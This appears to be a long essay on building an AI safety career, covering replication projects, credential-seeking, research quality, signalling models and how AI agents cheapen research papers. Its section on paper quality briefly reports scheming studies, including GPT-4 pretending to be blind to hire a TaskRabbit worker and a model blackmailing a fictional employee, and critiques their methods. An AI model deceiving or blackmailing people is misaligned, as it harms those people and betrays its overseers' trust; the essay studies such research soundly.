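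Nanda's more recent guide separates the two aims in time. He allows at most a month for the basics, followed by two to four weeks of throwaway projects that take one to five days each. He tells people not to worry about novelty, fashion or public output during those weeks, and to spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong and what they would do differently. He advises them to choose projects more carefully and write them up only after this period, when he says public output becomes their best credential for a job, a doctorate or informal mentorship.

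This schedule would leave an engineer only about five to seven weeks of the three months to produce something to show employers. But by then the engineer would be better at research and less likely to commit to a bad idea.

BlueDot's guide fits the process into 20 to 40 hours. One option is to reproduce a single finding with a small tweak, without worrying much about novelty. Another is to fix a paper's broken or badly documented code so that the next person can use it. BlueDot wants people to spend at least a full day on the write-up. A reader pointed out that finding a suitable paper could take up much of the time, because the code has to need work but still be something a newcomer can repair.

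Replication can be more useful to the field than the 3 points in the example suggest. Nanda says that many papers are highly misleading or false, and he is sure that at least one he co-authored in the past year or two is substantially false. An engineer who shows that a widely used result doesn't hold up would save other people a lot of work. But this finding can look like a botched replication, so a beginner has to rule out their own mistakes before anyone will believe it.

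Some employers have also valued replication more than the example assumes. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, Google DeepMind's safety team once said, as a rough test, that it would probably want to interview research engineer candidates who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours, so the engineer in the example could just about do this. If such an employer valued the replication at 9 points instead of 4, its expected credential value would be 8.1, slightly more than the extension's. However, the test is old, and a replication is probably weaker evidence of skill now that coding assistants can write much of the program.

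80,000 Hours advises people to keep proof of their replications by putting the code on GitHub or blogging about their progress. It also suggests asking for feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours on it, perhaps from an organisation where they would like to work. Asking takes very little effort and could keep an applicant from spending three months on a paper that nobody cares about.

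### The case for simply getting good

Hobbhahn thinks applicants should worry less about how they look to employers. His main advice in *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* is to "focus on getting good" at the core skill of the job and ignore most other things. He gives examples of what to avoid, such as practising programming puzzles all day, building a network to get a job you can't do, or joining lots of projects for the visibility without contributing much. He expects these shortcuts to fail because interviewers have usually seen far more interviews than the candidate has, and anyone who gets past them will soon have to do the actual work.

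If he is right, projects chosen for employability are often the same as those chosen for learning. An engineer who wants to work on evaluations should build evaluations, because they will learn by doing so and employers want to see that work.

A project also tests whether the engineer likes the work, as Hobbhahn found from his own false starts. He suggests that people ask whether they would do the work if nobody cared about it. In his experience, status, money and fashion can keep someone motivated for a couple of months, until the work gets difficult. A three-month project may be just long enough for an engineer to find out that they chose the topic for one of those reasons. BlueDot's *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?* also describes a project as a low-commitment test and recommends trying the work before spending a long time on general study. It recommends that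 people with a strong portfolio apply for jobs first and do a project later.

Nanda reaches a similar conclusion from the employer's side. He thinks doing good research and sharing it is the best way to give hiring managers evidence that is hard to fake. If the research is good enough, interviews may only check for warning signs and confirm that the person can code. BlueDot reports that several hiring managers fast-tracked candidates or made them offers because of excellent projects. However, it does not say how many candidates with excellent projects were rejected, and it runs its own project programme.

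These arguments are much stronger for learning than for impact. A good engineer can spend three months on a question whose answer helps nobody. In the example, the extension and the ill-defined question might require equal skill, and attempting either would prepare an engineer better for an interview. Hobbhahn's advice gives them no reason to prefer the question that matters more to the field. The advice also helps only if they get an interview, and an unfinished project may not get them one.

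### When the advice is to put credentials first

Some advisers recommend work that does little except help people get hired. *So you want to work on technical AI safety* says that the programming skills needed to get a job differ from those needed to do it. Its author sympathises with people who find this unfair, but still tells them to practise puzzles from the website LeetCode until they can reliably solve one of medium difficulty in under 30 minutes. Hobbhahn doubts that such practice makes much difference. The two may have different candidates in mind, since someone who fails a timed coding test never gets to show the deeper skill that Hobbhahn looks for.

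Prospective doctoral students get the clearest advice to put credentials first. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* recommends positions likely to lead to a conference paper, with supervisors who are well known or can write a detailed reference. It says these advantages tend to matter more early on than direct work on alignment. 80,000 Hours estimates that admission to a machine learning doctorate probably requires something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. It also warns that AI safety internships sometimes offer less mentorship and fewer chances to publish.

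If the engineer wanted a doctorate, this advice would favour a publishable project outside AI safety over a less publishable one inside it. The field would gain nothing from those three months unless the publication led to a doctorate, and the doctorate led to better safety research than the engineer could otherwise have done. But a doctorate takes four to six years, according to 80,000 Hours, and the engineer's interests could change in that time. The case for putting credentials first is therefore weaker for people whose next job doesn't require a doctorate.

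*Reflections on my first year of AI safety research* describes pursuing a credential without a research aim. Its author wanted to get into MATS, then called SERI MATS, and applied widely within the programme. Looking back, the author thinks the goal should have been to do good research in a particular subfield, with MATS as one possible step toward it, and recommends the programme to people who already have a clear idea of what they want to do. The author still benefited from MATS, which encouraged participants to visit a shared office, where the author met the collaborator for the next project.

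## Does credential-seeking distort the research that gets produced?

An engineer who picks a low-risk project over a useful one changes only three months of their own work, but if hundreds of applicants do the same, they could change what the whole field studies. Critics of AI safety research have made three related complaints: that research crowds into established agendas where progress is easy to show, that papers get worse because people write small, quick or overclaimed ones, and that people train as researchers when they would be more useful in policy, management or communications.

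Any of these claims could be true without the others, and for reasons unrelated to hiring. A critic who blames credential-seeking has to show both that the problem exists and that people would do something different if they weren't trying to impress employers. Most of the evidence is about whether the problems exist.

### Work that is easy to show

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. He attributes this mainly to selection. In his example, two new graduates, Alice and Bob, join a programme such as MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge.

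In Wentworth's example, after a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and carries on, and funders keep paying him, although Wentworth thinks he has made no progress on anything that matters for human survival.

Funding people based on their output can shift research toward easier problems even when nobody chooses a topic to impress anyone. In an example with invented numbers, 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. In each round of funding, 20% of those on the hard problem and 80% of those on the easy one have something to show, and only those people continue. After one round, 10 people are left on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one. After two rounds, there are 2 and 32. The hard problem's share has fallen from half to about 6%, even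 though nobody has changed their mind about which problem is more important.

Whether this is a loss depends on why Alice's work on the hard problem produced so little. If she had no way to make progress on it, she was right to leave. The field loses if she would have succeeded with another year, or if the next five people each spend months finding out what she already knew. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could be the right ones, but in this essay he assumes they mostly aren't and refers readers elsewhere for the argument.

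Wentworth also thinks many newcomers flinch away from hard problems. In his example, a third researcher, Carol, glimpses the core of a hard problem, sees no way to start, and turns back to something easier without quite noticing. He says people who do this will always find some justification for it. That makes his claim difficult to test, because nothing Carol could say in her own defence would count against it.

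He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, since he thinks most current newcomers can't make progress on the hard problems. If he is right, changing what employers reward would not help much, because most applicants would still have no results on those problems even if employers gave them more time.

Reviewers on LessWrong later disagreed about Wentworth's essay. One found its points about the streetlight effect and flinching insightful. Another said he got checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS fellows, and that much of what he objects to is people sensibly working where they can make progress.

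### Problems that are hard to explain

Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, makes an argument that is easy to confuse with Wentworth's. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. Because they are unlikely to release an AI system while such a problem is visibly unsolved, solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems they have not noticed. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe, and that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

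Dai's point is about the problem, whereas an employer has to judge the applicant's project. An applicant could write a very clear paper on a problem no company leader has heard of. Dai connects the two only briefly, noting that problems obscure to leaders are also more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders, and therefore neglected.

Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* gives the example of whether AI systems will be competent at philosophy. Dai cites a philosopher who thought such questions important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. Someone who spent three months on one would probably struggle to find an employer able to judge the result, so here the pressure to impress employers and the neglect Dai describes would reinforce each other.

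Commenters doubted that leaders would hold back a release because of an unsolved problem, however obvious. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself MechaHitler. The same commenter suspected that many obscure problems are obscure for good reason. Dai also suggests that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, might reply that aligning today's models may be a necessary step toward aligning far more capable ones. In that case, a job market that rewards work on today's models would still lead people to do useful work.

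### The experimenters employers want

Employers mostly want Iterators, who run experiments within an existing agenda. But after its 2025 interviews, MATS suggested that the field may gain more from producing people who set new agendas than from producing more people to work on existing ones. Even if that is true, every employer could still be choosing sensibly. yams and colleagues found that most small organisations exist to pursue one founder's idea. Such an organisation gains a lot from another person who can run experiments, but little from someone who wants to pursue a different idea. Much of the benefit of a new agenda goes to people who work elsewhere.

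MATS did not estimate how much more an agenda-setter is worth. A bad agenda can waste several people's time, and one person told yams and colleagues that plenty of "idea guys" did not have very good ideas.

Their interviews also contain some evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. In 2024, apparently large numbers of people who wanted to set their own agendas were applying to MATS and similar programmes, even though few organisations wanted to hire them. Such ambition could also bring status, since people in the field seemed to admire anyone with a complete theory of how advanced AI could go wrong. If the range of topics narrows, this probably happens more when programmes, funders and employers decide whom to accept than when applicants decide what to work on.

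### Other reasons for crowding

A fellow's first paper may follow a fashionable agenda because the mentor proposed the topic, as mentors do in several programmes. Thirty papers on one topic could therefore reflect the interests of ten mentors more than the thirty fellows' beliefs about what would get them a job.

Funders have preferences too. Those who supported independent researchers told yams and colleagues that they would rather see more proposals on a few promising directions than a profusion of speculative new ones. The field depends on a small group of donors. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups that work on the transition to very powerful AI. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

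The surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability shows how hard these causes are to separate. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge misguided and blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. In 2024, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who study language models, gave more mundane reasons: students need advisers, funders need people to fund, and "there is free pizza". The field may also become less crowded without intervention, since Google DeepMind announced in the week of Transformer's article that it was pulling back from some of this work.

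Companies also narrow the range of research topics. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely review papers before release, mostly for how they will look, and that researchers avoid projects they don't expect to be able to publish. Wentworth similarly suspects that a company racing to build powerful AI will adopt whichever theory of safety is easiest to reconcile with racing. Researchers with permanent jobs would still face both pressures.

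A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* offers a historical explanation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pioneered the mathematical study of idealised agents, which the commenter considers essential to any serious approach to alignment. When MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that the approach was doomed. They may have been wrong, but they based that conclusion on the research rather than on concern for their CVs.

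Credential-seeking overlaps with some of these causes, because a topic makes a good credential when funders and mentors like it. A newcomer who picks such a topic may be deferring to experts or trying to please them, and may not know which. *What just happened?*, an essay critical of the field, still describes alignment researchers as thinking about their impact more seriously and earnestly than any community of similar size. If that is right, a good share of the crowding comes from people who sincerely think the popular topics are the important ones.

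### Are the papers worse?

The best-documented criticisms of AI safety research concern work by established teams and companies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The twelve reviewers, all from the UK's AI Security Institute, concluded that the studies relied too heavily on anecdotes and often lacked control conditions. In one often-repeated anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and pretended to be blind. People who tell it often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

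Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Those attempts looked like a triumph until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between a chimp called Nim and his trainers. Terrace found that the trainers were unknowingly prompting Nim to make the right signs.

A researcher who had worked on several of the criticised studies welcomed the paper and largely agreed with its points about controls and anecdotes. But he defended some work without controls, arguing that a single clear violation is enough to refute a company's claim that its model always follows the rules. He also rejected the paper's criticism of researchers for describing models in terms of beliefs and intentions, because he thinks those are the right terms.

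Summerfield and colleagues say the ape researchers stood to gain fame from a positive result, but attribute the risk of bias in research on scheming mainly to genuine worry about AI and to a small, close-knit group of authors. Both would remain even if researchers in the field didn't need to look for jobs.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. Only one met the standard for disclosure, and none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Four reported how their systems performed in the worst case or under attack, and those were the four papers on adversarial testing or robustness.

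This is a pilot for a larger study. Navaie scored all ten papers alone, and his paper also proposes a code of conduct for the field. With a sample this small, the true share of papers citing independent verification could be as high as 28%, according to his confidence interval. New papers can also seldom cite replications of their results, because nobody has had time to do them. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether alignment papers are worse than other machine learning papers.

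Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, write that when companies claim a leading AI model is safe enough to release, the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to check. They call this an evidential inversion. For example, a company may report that outside testers found its model gave no serious help with weapons, but not publish how they tested it. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because the test questions may be dangerous. Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS to use confidential reviewers for such cases, and to make authors weaken any claim that nobody outside can examine.

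The pressure on these companies is commercial and legal, so the inversion is weak evidence about applicants. If anything, applicants have a reason to be more open, because a recruiter can't judge code they keep private.

Similar problems occur outside AI safety. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how academic papers in applied fields report what AI can do, and asks whether readers can learn anything about current systems from a result on GPT-3.5, an old model. No published audit seems to have compared safety papers by job seekers with those by people in secure jobs, so the claim that credential-seeking lowers quality in AI safety rests mostly on evidence from other sciences.

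### Selection for weak methods

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, argue that methods can get worse even if every scientist is honest. If some laboratories publish more because they check their work less carefully, their students get more of the jobs and take the same habits with them. Careless methods then spread, although nobody chose them to get ahead.

"The Natural Selection of Bad Science" (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) presents a computer simulation of how rewarding publication affects research methods. Each simulated laboratory has a level of effort, and more effort means fewer false positives but also fewer papers. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to pass on their methods to new ones, while old laboratories disappear. In the simulation, effort fell and the share of published findings that were false rose.

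Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, report that in one version the false positive rate, the chance of a positive result when there is no real effect, climbed to 0.67. To see what that means, suppose for illustration that one in ten tested ideas is true. The laboratories in this version detect a true effect 80% of the time, so the share of positive results that are false is:

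0.9 × 0.67 / (0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 88%

At the conventional false positive rate of 0.05, it would be 36%.

Real science provides weaker evidence than the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, the studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small but real effect, and that chance did not improve over five decades, despite a famous warning in 1962. Small studies are cheap, and researchers can run many until something looks significant. However, the simulation predicts that methods deteriorate, while these figures show only that methods did not improve, which habit and tight budgets could also explain.

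Smaldino and McElreath also cite figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. This looks like the rising threshold in Spence's model, but we can't tell from publication counts whether the later hires' papers were less careful.

Another model, by Higginson and Munafò, supports a similar conclusion. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* reports that, in this model, the best strategy for research groups, though not for science, is to spend most of their effort on novel results from small studies with only a 10% to 40% chance of detecting a real effect.

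### What carries over to AI safety

The models assume that the number of publications largely decides who succeeds. AI safety employers say they give more weight to a trusted colleague's opinion, and a colleague who has watched a candidate work often knows how careful the candidate is. The assumption fits the first screening better, since a recruiter with a minute per application can see that a candidate has a paper but not whether they ran extra checks.

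Adding subjects to a study of people or animals is expensive, but a safety researcher testing an existing model can often run another thousand prompts for very little money, and so has less excuse for a tiny sample. Training many models is still expensive, though. Cheap experiments also make it tempting to try fifty prompts and report only the one that produced alarming behaviour.

Journals have traditionally preferred positive results. Researchers can post negative results on a forum without a journal's approval, but readers can ignore them. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter beforehand. Researchers competing for attention on Twitter have much the same reason to prefer striking results as those competing for space in a journal.

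In the model, research habits pass from mentor to trainee, and this may happen faster in AI safety than in other fields. A doctoral student picks up a supervisor's habits over several years, while a fellow picks up a mentor's in about ten weeks and may soon be mentoring others. Good habits would spread just as quickly, so the effect depends on how programmes choose their mentors.

Many researchers skip peer review because it is slow. According to Transformer, peer review in machine learning is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. Forum comments come sooner, but mostly from people who share the author's assumptions.

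Transformer worries more that the field's researchers and funders may mistake agreement within the group for truth because they share offices, friends and partners in a few cities. Academic language researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream conferences.

In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. People who badly needed formal publications would have found the time, so for established researchers, insularity seems to have been a bigger problem than credential-seeking. Newcomers differ because they don't yet work with the people they want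 to talk to.

### The case for publishing

Public work is one of the few ways to join such a group without knowing anyone in it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows than to vet a random person from the internet. If employers stopped looking at research output, many would probably rely even more on acquaintances.

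Writing for publication also forces people to say exactly what they are claiming. Summerfield and colleagues criticised a study in which a model blackmailed a fictional employee. They could do so partly because the study's published materials described how the scenario had closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal. A researcher replied that the artificial set-up had been obvious in every discussion of the study. Anyone can read the study and decide who is right because it was published rather than kept inside a company.

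The simulation of bad science contained an error, which other people found because the simulation was public. Kohrt first rebuilt it from the written description, without looking at the original code, and one result differed. In the original program, laboratories' tendency to repeat earlier studies evolved but had no effect on their behavior. In the corrected version, replication rose to nearly 100% for a while, because quick, careless replications were easy to publish, and then fell again. Effort still collapsed, and Smaldino and McElreath (2023) acknowledged the error in a correction to their original paper but kept their conclusions.

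That correction took seven years, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that just reading the code would have caught the mistake. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological studies are ever replicated. Publication makes checking possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. People who want jobs will do more of it if employers give them credit.

Employers could also reward people for reporting what didn't work. *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, a 2019 follow-up to the simulation, discusses registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Such papers report negative results much more often than the general literature. An employer or fellowship that judged applicants partly on a plan written before the experiment would reduce the pressure to find something exciting.

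### Are people steered away from other jobs?

The complaint about roles concerns training more than papers. After six months of unsuccessful fellowship applications, one applicant spent about 30 hours in 2025 looking into the matter and counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety. Only three were for people who don't want to be researchers. In an earlier survey, 25 leaders in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that funds much of the field, had named leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the skills they most wanted.

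The applicant saw two problems. Someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might be far better at advocacy, but would see research as the only recognised way into the field. And an organisation hiring a manager may prefer a former MATS fellow to an experienced manager from outside, because the fellowship looks like proof of commitment.

A commenter who had done a lot of hiring for safety work defended that preference, arguing that a researcher can learn to manage people adequately, but a manager without a technical background can't easily learn enough to set research priorities. The applicant replied that this had changed their mind. A former civil servant who teaches mathematics also agreed. They had once taught technical skills to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation, and every one of those staff had dropped out.

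Still, the same experienced commenter admitted that familiar credentials give people an advantage. Four successful hires had looked less committed on paper, and the commenter thought the organisation might well have passed over two or three of them if whoever read their CVs had missed what made them stand out.

None of the three non-research fellowships accepted more than 2% of applicants. Even if some people applied to everything, this suggests that many want to do non-research work and that there are too few places to train. One possible reason, noted by another commenter, is that employers hesitate to take on operations trainees because badly done operations work can damage an organisation, whereas a beginner's research rarely does much harm.

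The shortage of managers may also have little to do with fellowships. According to yams and colleagues, good managers are plentiful in the wider job market, and safety organisations often successfully hire managers with little background in the field. Yet too few were arriving in 2024 to meet demand. By the 2025 estimate of the field's size, the number of non-technical staff is growing faster than the number of technical staff, so if research credentials are drawing people away from other jobs, they haven't stopped those jobs from growing.

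### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful data would follow the same people before and after they got secure jobs, and record what they worked on.

| Explanation for crowded topics | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Applicants choose topics to impress employers | People move to less popular topics once they have a secure job and a free choice |
| Fellows inherit their mentors' agendas | Topics match the mentor's, even where the fellow had proposed something else when applying |
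| Funders favour certain topics | Topics shift after a funder changes its priorities, even among people with secure jobs |
| The popular topics are the better choice | People with secure jobs and a free choice stay where they are |

Most new jobs don't let people choose their topic freely, because the employer sets the agenda, so the study would have to concentrate on tenured academics, people with multi-year grants, and perhaps founders. People also tend to stay with what they already know, so someone who chose a topic to get hired might still be working on it ten years later.

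A study of whether job security changes what researchers work on would need a comparison group, because research fashions change for everyone. Suppose the share of 40 researchers working on unpopular topics rises from 10% to 25% after they get secure jobs, while over the same period the share among 40 similar people who are still looking rises from 10% to 20%. Only the difference of 5 percentage points between the two increases could be an effect of job security. That is two people in a group of 40, which could easily be chance. In a field of one or two thousand people, a convincing study might need to include most of those who have ever changed jobs.

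Quality would be easier to study. Experienced researchers could grade papers that the same authors wrote shortly before and after getting a job, without knowing which were which, and check whether the conclusions went beyond the evidence. Authors usually improve with practice, so here too the graders would need, for comparison, papers by people of similar experience who were still looking for work.

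## What does a paper show when AI can do much of the work?

Employers can learn about an applicant from a finished project only if the project was hard to finish. Until recently, writing the code, running the experiments and drafting the paper were hard enough to distinguish strong applicants from weak ones. AI agents, language models that can run programs and work for days without supervision, now do much of this work, so employers learn less about an applicant from a good project than they used to.

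### What agents can do on their own

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested agents on the kind of work that applicants put on a CV. The agents worked on the main questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so they couldn't look up the answers. One submission, partly by UK AISI staff, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resembles its usual data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and processors for its experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

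The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers. But the authors rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. One author called the experiments "bizarre".

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors', but the agents gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests too small to be conclusive. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. AI reviewing tools pointed out many of the faults that human experts later found. A good researcher might have started again, but the agents mostly added caveats and kept going. Both finished with more than half of their money unspent.

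Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. They had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. AI companies have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what an agent can do by the end of 2026.

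People who work with AI achieve much more than these agents did alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR investigated Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's researchers used mainly as an assistant. Staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR collected these estimates in informal polls and interviews, and people may misjudge their own productivity. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. He also says that Anthropic redacted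 a lot of the report, which makes METR's work harder to check.

An applicant can therefore get a complete but poor paper in about a week. For each of the two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, the model cost only about $1,000 to $1,250, and processors cost extra. A specialist who reads such a paper will probably reject it, as the original authors did. A recruiter with a minute for each CV sees a title and a link, and may count the paper as research output.

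Peer review gives recruiters some protection against weak papers, but less than it seems to. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Someone who can produce papers with little effort can take advantage of this inconsistency by submitting many of them. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a person who submits ten different ones has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and the recruiter won't see the rejections because people don't list them on a CV.

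### The earlier examples with cheaper projects

In the signalling example based on Spence's model, a project took an able applicant 3 months and a weaker one 12, and the better chance of a job was worth 6 months of work, so only the able applicant did the project. Suppose AI cuts the time to 1 month for the able applicant and 2 months for the weaker one. Both will then do it, and an employer who wants to tell them apart has to ask for more.

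| Projects required | Able applicant's cost | Weaker applicant's cost | Who does them, if the better chance is worth 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 2 months | Both |
| 3 | 3 months | 6 months | The able applicant, while the weaker one breaks even |
| 4 | 4 months | 8 months | Only the able applicant |
| 5 | 5 months | 10 months | Only the able applicant |
| 6 | 6 months | 12 months | Not the weaker applicant, while the able one breaks even |

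The employer has to raise the requirement to four or five projects. Able applicants then need at least four months to show what they could once show with one three-month project, even though AI has made each project much quicker.

This happens because AI helped the weaker applicant more. To deter weaker applicants, the requirement has to take them more than 6 months. An able applicant then has to spend more than 1.5 months on it if weaker applicants take four times as long, but more than 3 months if they take only twice as long. If AI had shortened everyone's work by the same proportion, to 1 month per project for the able applicant and 4 for the weaker one, two projects would have been enough, and the able applicant would have saved a month.

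The other example concerned 1,000 applicants, 100 of them strong. Originally 60% of the strong applicants and 15% of the others had a project, and seeing one raised the chance that an applicant was strong from 10% to 31%. If AI raises those rates to 80% and 60%, then 80 strong applicants and 540 others have a project:

P(strong, given a project) = 80 / (80 + 540) ≈ 13%

The employer learns very little from the project, and interviewing only people who have one means 620 interviews instead of 195. An applicant without a project has a 20 in 380 chance of being strong, or about 5%, almost the same as before. With these numbers, having a project hardly helps an applicant, even though lacking one hurts about as much as before. Applicants would be right to feel that they need a project and to complain that employers ignore it.

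These numbers are invented, and AI could have the opposite effect. If it cut the stronger applicant's time from 3 months to 2 weeks and the weaker applicant's only from 12 months to 8, one project would still be enough to tell them apart, and the stronger applicant would save more than two months. The outcome depends on whether AI helps strong applicants or weak ones more.

### More papers, and limits on them

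Monthly submissions to arXiv, the preprint server that most machine learning researchers use, rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). They took about eight years to double and then about two years to double again. Submissions in the main AI category grew more than sixfold in those last two years (The Insider, 2026). Boboris says AI tools are helping to drive the increase but doesn't estimate how much of it they explain.

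On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while the site works out good practice with AI. Rejected papers count toward the limit, and a paper with several authors counts only against the one who uploads it. The science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the rule by taking turns uploading.

arXiv's limit of two papers a month will do little to restore the value of a paper to employers. It still allows 24 a year, and the able applicant in the example needs only four or five. arXiv designed the rule to protect its volunteer moderators, who have to look at every submission. The Insider quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council as saying that a relatively small share of authors submits many low-quality papers.

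Limiting how many papers an employer considers would affect applicants more. A working group in theoretical computer science proposed in September 2026 that hiring committees review at most three works per applicant. In the example, three projects are not quite enough to deter weaker applicants, so a committee with this rule couldn't identify the stronger ones by counting papers. It would have to read the papers, but there would be fewer of them, and nobody would gain by producing a fourth. The rule would work well if readers could tell a sound paper from one that only seems sound in the time they had.

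### A model of hiring with AI-assisted papers

AI models can now make progress on long-standing problems in mathematics, so a person may publish a strong result without understanding the subject in depth. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (Pal and Park, 2026) models how this affects university hiring, mainly in mathematics and the theoretical sciences. Unlike the employers in Spence's model, the recruiters in this one can also test applicants, though imperfectly.

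Applicants in the model have high, medium or low potential. Those with high or medium potential choose between deep study, which always gives them a full understanding of the field, and shallow study with AI, which never does. Deep study takes more effort, especially for medium-potential applicants. High-potential applicants write many papers either way, while medium-potential applicants write many only if they use AI. Low-potential applicants have no choice and end up with few papers and no understanding.

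The recruiter sees only whether an applicant has many papers or few and whether they pass an interview, not the applicant's type or how they studied. Everyone who understands the field passes, and those who don't understand it fail with probability τ, the accuracy of the interview. A hire is worth *A* to the recruiter if they have many papers, plus *B* if they understand the field. Turning an applicant away is worth *r*. The job is worth *W* to an applicant, and deep study takes more effort than shallow study, by δ_H for high-potential applicants and δ_M for medium-potential ones.

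Pal and Park find five equilibria in which nobody chooses at random. In an equilibrium, no applicant or recruiter could do better by changing only their own behaviour. The percentages in the table come from their formulas, for a pool in which 20% of applicants have high potential, 50% medium and 30% low. The first percentage is for an interview accuracy of 0.6, and the second is for 0.9.

| Who studies deeply | Whom the recruiter hires | When this can happen | Hires who understand the field |
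|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | *A* < *r* | No hires |
| High potential only | People with many papers who pass | *A* < *r*, *B* ≥ (*r* − *A*)/μ₁ and τ*W* ≥ δ_H | 50% or 80% |
| High and medium potential | Anyone who passes | *A* < *r*, *B* ≥ *r*/μ₀ and τ*W* ≥ δ_M | 85% or 96% |
| Medium potential only | People with few papers who pass | *A* < *r* and *B* ≥ *r*/μ₀ | 81% or 94% |
| Nobody | Anyone with many papers | *A* ≥ *r* | 0% |

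Here μ₁ is the chance that someone with many papers who passes the interview understands the field, assuming only high-potential applicants study deeply. μ₀ is the same chance for someone with few papers, assuming medium-potential applicants study deeply.

Take the case in which only high-potential applicants study deeply, and imagine 100 applicants. The 20 with high potential have many papers and pass the interview. The 50 with medium potential use AI and have many papers too, so only 20 of the 70 people with many papers, or 29%, understand the field. An interview with an accuracy of 0.6 stops 30 of the 50 AI users and lets 20 through:

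μ₁ = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.5

So half of the people with many papers who pass are genuine. With an accuracy of 0.9, only 5 AI users pass, and the genuine share rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.8.

This pattern can last only if hiring is worthwhile for the recruiter and deep study is worthwhile for the applicant. If turning someone away is worth 1 to the recruiter and many papers are worth 0.5, *B* must be at least 1 with the weaker interview but only 0.625 with the better one. A high-potential applicant who studies deeply is sure to get the job, while one who relies on AI gets it with probability 1 − τ. Deep study therefore raises the applicant's expected benefit by τ*W*, so it is worthwhile if the effort offsets no more than 60% of the job's value with the weaker interview, or 90% with the better one.

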